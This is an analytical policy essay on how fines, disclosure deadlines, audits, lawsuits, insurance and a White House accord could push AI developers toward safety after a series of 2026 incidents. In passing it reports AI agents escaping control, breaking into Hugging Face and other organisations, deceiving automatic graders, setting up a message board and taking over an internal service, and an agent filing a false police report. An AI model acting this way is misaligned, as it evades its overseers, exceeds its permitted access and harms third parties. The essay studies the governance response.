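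The EU fine is large enough to influence a launch, though 11 days' revenue is probably an overestimate for a fast-growing company. The maximum fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year. A company that earned $10 billion last year and now earns at a rate of $65 billion a year would face a maximum of $300 million, less than two days' revenue.

Small fines also do little to encourage disclosure. In the earlier disclosure example, the company stayed silent unless it thought the chance of exposure was above 33.3%. A $1 million fine for concealment would lower that threshold to 33.2%, and a $1.95 billion fine would lower it to about 4%.

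Even a small fine can matter indirectly, because an official finding that a company broke its safety framework would help people suing it and might worry business customers. But these effects depend on officials bringing cases, and California had not announced a penalty under SB 53 over the alleged breach involving GPT-5.3-Codex.

### When the company writes the rule

Because SB 53 lets large developers write the frameworks they must follow, a strict framework is riskier to publish than a vague one. Suppose two companies have identical monitoring. The first promises to stop a training run within an hour of a severe alert, and the second promises to respond "in a timely manner". Both then take two and a half hours, as OpenAI did in September 2026. Only the first has clearly broken its promise and exposed itself to a fine.

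Raising the fines without changing anything else could therefore make frameworks worse. A company loses little by making precise commitments when the fine is $1 million per violation, but if the fine were 3% of turnover, its lawyers would probably want to remove every number from its framework.

SB 53 also lets a developer relax its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from replacing its promise to pause with a weaker one. According to a California Assembly analysis, the ban on misleading statements exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is fair to a company that makes an honest mistake, but it also helps one whose framework can be read in several ways.

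One remedy is for the law to require each company to state a threshold, a deadline, who must act and who may override, but let the company choose the threshold and deadline. Regulators could then compare companies, and a developer that allowed itself a week to respond to a severe alert would have to defend that choice publicly. The EU's approach goes further. Developers that sign the code write their own frameworks, but the Commission can judge whether their measures are adequate.

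### Which break-ins would have been late?

The break-ins that AI companies disclosed during the summer of 2026 fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to cases that cause harm. Under the final text, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

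One part of the definition requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive automatic graders during a test of hacking rather than deception. A prosecutor could perhaps have built a case on that, but would have had to prove the higher risk of catastrophe.

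The next table assumes that every break-in was reportable. It treats the first known notice to anyone outside the company as the report, although the laws require a report to officials and companies may have told officials privately. The five-day deadline comes from the EU code's rule for serious cybersecurity breaches.

| Episode | Company noticed | First known notice | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
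|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 19 to 20 July | 20 July | In time | In time | In time |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | By 12 August | 10 September | Late | Late | Late |
| Anthropic: three organisations | 23 to 24 July | 27 July | Borderline | In time | In time |
| Meta: one company | No date | 5 August | Late if it noticed before 2 August | Late if before 31 July | Late if before 21 July |
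| Google: three companies | No date | 18 September | Late if it noticed before 15 September | Late if before 13 September | Late if before 3 September |

The Medicare notice would have missed even California's deadline by at least two weeks. Google would have met it only if it had not discovered the break-ins from May until September, or had told someone earlier.

A deadline that starts on discovery does not bind a company that never looks for incidents. The weeks before Anthropic searched its records would not have counted against it. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 addresses this problem. Constantin reports that OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information,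 so near misses would count.

OpenAI's definition would still exclude the most useful early warnings, such as the agents' message board and their takeover of an internal service, because neither clearly involved another organisation's confidential data. A report on either could have led outsiders to ask questions before the attack on Hugging Face.

Outsiders will learn little from the incident reports because SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary. Officials may still share them with other parts of government. The state's emergency services office is due to give legislators its first annual report on these incidents on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If episodes like the summer's break-ins do not count as incidents, that report may contain very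 little.

### Audits

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law, which goes further than California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An audit could have caught the gap between OpenAI's August monitoring rules and its slow response in September, if the auditor had to check compliance with those rules. It would not fix a weak framework, because a company can fully comply with a promise that requires almost nothing.

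California has regulated the auditors instead. Under SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have financial or business interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors must also keep their reports for at least ten years. Accenture, which shares a business group with Anthropic, might struggle to meet the independence rule.

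Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. The registration rule was due to start in January 2029, but Newsom soon ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing approved auditors inside frontier companies. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

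Auditors still want to keep paying clients, even under independence rules. A state agency could assign auditors or rotate them every few years, so that an auditor would lose less by giving a client an unfavorable report.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Damages from a lawsuit can far exceed a state fine, but the injured person must first win the case. In an ordinary negligence case, they must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused a foreseeable harm. A product liability claim can succeed without proof of carelessness if a defect in the product caused the injury, but American courts have not settled when a chatbot counts as a product. New EU rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one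 excessively difficult to prove.

California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in avoids some of these burdens. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He can win without showing that any particular person lost money, but he must prove that OpenAI acted unlawfully, unfairly or deceptively, or that it unreasonably endangered the public.

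Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and says the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered attacks go back nearly a decade, which helps the state show that the company understood the danger.

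OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is partly true, since Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins. But a common practice can still be careless, and OpenAI had an alert about its agents two weeks before the attack.

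Liability can discourage companies from using tripwires. A company that monitors its models creates records that a plaintiff can use to prove it knew of a danger, so its lawyers might prefer fewer alerts, or fewer written ones. Courts can counter this by treating a failure to monitor as negligent in itself, and by giving credit to companies that act promptly on what they find.

The penalties available to California could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. With the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000 if the court counted only 80 losses of control, and $3.5 million if it counted each of the 700 or so agents in the attack. It could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements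 by how many people received them. California courts used a similar approach when they ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each violation.

A court order may worry OpenAI more than the penalties. Bonta wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless it has outside oversight. Such an order would act much like the suspension of Cruise's permit, though a judge would decide whether the safeguards were good enough for the work to resume.

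On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sought something broader, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites incidents such as a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be hard for groups whose main concern is a future catastrophe.

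### Harm that no company could pay for

Liability works best when a harm is moderate in size and easy to trace. The company's share of a harm is roughly

chance of being held liable × share of the damage it can pay.

A company that can pay at most $100 billion will not lose more than that, however much damage it does. The next table uses the same six-week delay as before, which costs $600 million and cuts the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. It assumes victims have a 50% chance of winning their case.

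| Size of the disaster | Expected harm that waiting prevents | Expected payment that waiting saves the company |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $500 million |

The company ships in all three cases. In the first, delay would cost more than the harm it would prevent. In the third, waiting would prevent 20 times as much expected harm as the company counts, because a bankrupt company pays no more for a $1 trillion disaster than for a $100 billion one.

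Suppose better logs linking agents to their developers raised the chance of a successful case from 50% to 70%. Waiting would then save the company $700 million in expected liability under either of the larger disasters, which is enough to make it wait. But if the delay cost more than $1 billion, the company would not wait even if liability were certain, because cutting the risk by one percentage point would save at most 1% of the $100 billion it could pay.

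Someone harmed by an AI-assisted attack may not know which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker would have succeeded without it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become much worse. The company would then pay for part of the larger risk while it could still afford to. It is difficult to estimate how close an accident came to catastrophe, and expert witnesses could disagree by a factor of a thousand.

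### Should compliance protect a company?

Developers want a guarantee that they will not lose a lawsuit if they have followed the rules. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. California's new audit laws slightly favour developers, because an audit can help reduce their liability, according to Mondaq.

Some protection from liability would give companies a reason to submit to audits that the law does not require. It would also make costs more predictable, particularly for smaller firms that one large verdict could destroy. And after a disaster, a jury may find it obvious that the company should have waited, even if going ahead seemed reasonable at the time.

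The main argument against a complete shield is that companies would stop looking beyond the checklist. AI models change faster than standards do, and the company often learns of a new danger first. If a certificate meant the company paid nothing for the harm, liability would give it no financial reason to delay a launch over a fault the auditor had missed. Victims would also have to bear the losses themselves.

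A partial shield from liability seems better. An audit could create a presumption that the company took reasonable care, which a victim could rebut by showing that staff knew of a danger and did nothing. This would reward companies that respond to their alarms. The protection could also expire when the company makes a major change to its model.

### What insurers can add

Insurance could make companies pay for the risk of a dangerous release now, through premiums, rather than years later, through a lawsuit. For this to work, insurers would need to measure the risk and charge less to companies with good safeguards. So far, insurers have been cautious about AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. Customers of insurers that adopt these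 clauses must buy separate cover or carry the risk themselves.

Specialist cover does exist. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard, which ties the cover directly to safeguards. But its customers are mostly businesses that sell or use agents, and their likely losses are much smaller than those a frontier developer could cause.

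The largest developers have little insurance relative to their risks. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Suppose the policy covers $300 million and better monitoring cuts the yearly chance of a full claim from 5% to 3%. The insurer's expected loss would fall by $6 million a year, and it could lower the premium by at most about that much. The saving would not pay for a six-week delay, or for much of the computing power OpenAI devotes to monitoring.

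Frontier developers do not publish their insurance premiums, so outsiders cannot tell whether safeguards already lower them. Evidence from another industry suggests that premiums tied to risk can reduce accidents. The economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied underground fuel tanks in the American Midwest. After Michigan ended a state fund that had paid to clean up leaks, tank owners had to buy private insurance, and costly leaks fell by more than 20%. Insurers charged more for old, badly protected tanks, so owners had a reason to replace them.

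Fuel tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn what makes a leak likely. But an AI catastrophe may have no precedent, and a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers may respond by raising premiums for all developers or refusing to cover them, without learning which developer is safest. Insurance can also make a company less careful by paying for its mistakes.

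*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a carefully designed requirement to insure against catastrophes could overcome some of these problems, especially if developers shared a specialist insurer. Each would then have a financial interest in its rivals' safety, and the insurer could inspect them all. That might also reduce the pressure to race, because a company could learn from a trusted inspector that its rivals were taking precautions too. But the developers would own an insurer they set up together, so they would need rules to stop them from agreeing to lenient inspections.

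### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways". At each company, an internal team must check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator must assess them. An independent board committee must receive the results and ensure that any problems are fixed.

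The accord is clearer than many safety frameworks about who must act. If the companies implemented it seriously, an alert like the one that reached the wrong people at OpenAI in June would eventually reach a committee required to make sure staff fixed the problem. But the companies set no threshold for halting a model and no deadline for repairs, and they did not promise to delay a release during repairs.

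Verification is weaker still, because the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies plan to develop standards together. Under the accord's published commitments, the auditor's findings go to the board, with no promise to publish them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit if they were required.

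There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The text states that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

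The accord may acquire some legal force anyway. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company misled people about its safeguards. If that argument succeeds, a state could use a signed public promise in the same way, for example by showing that a company advertised an independent audit and never commissioned one. Vaguer promises would be much harder to enforce, because a company with any internal controls could argue that they were "robust".
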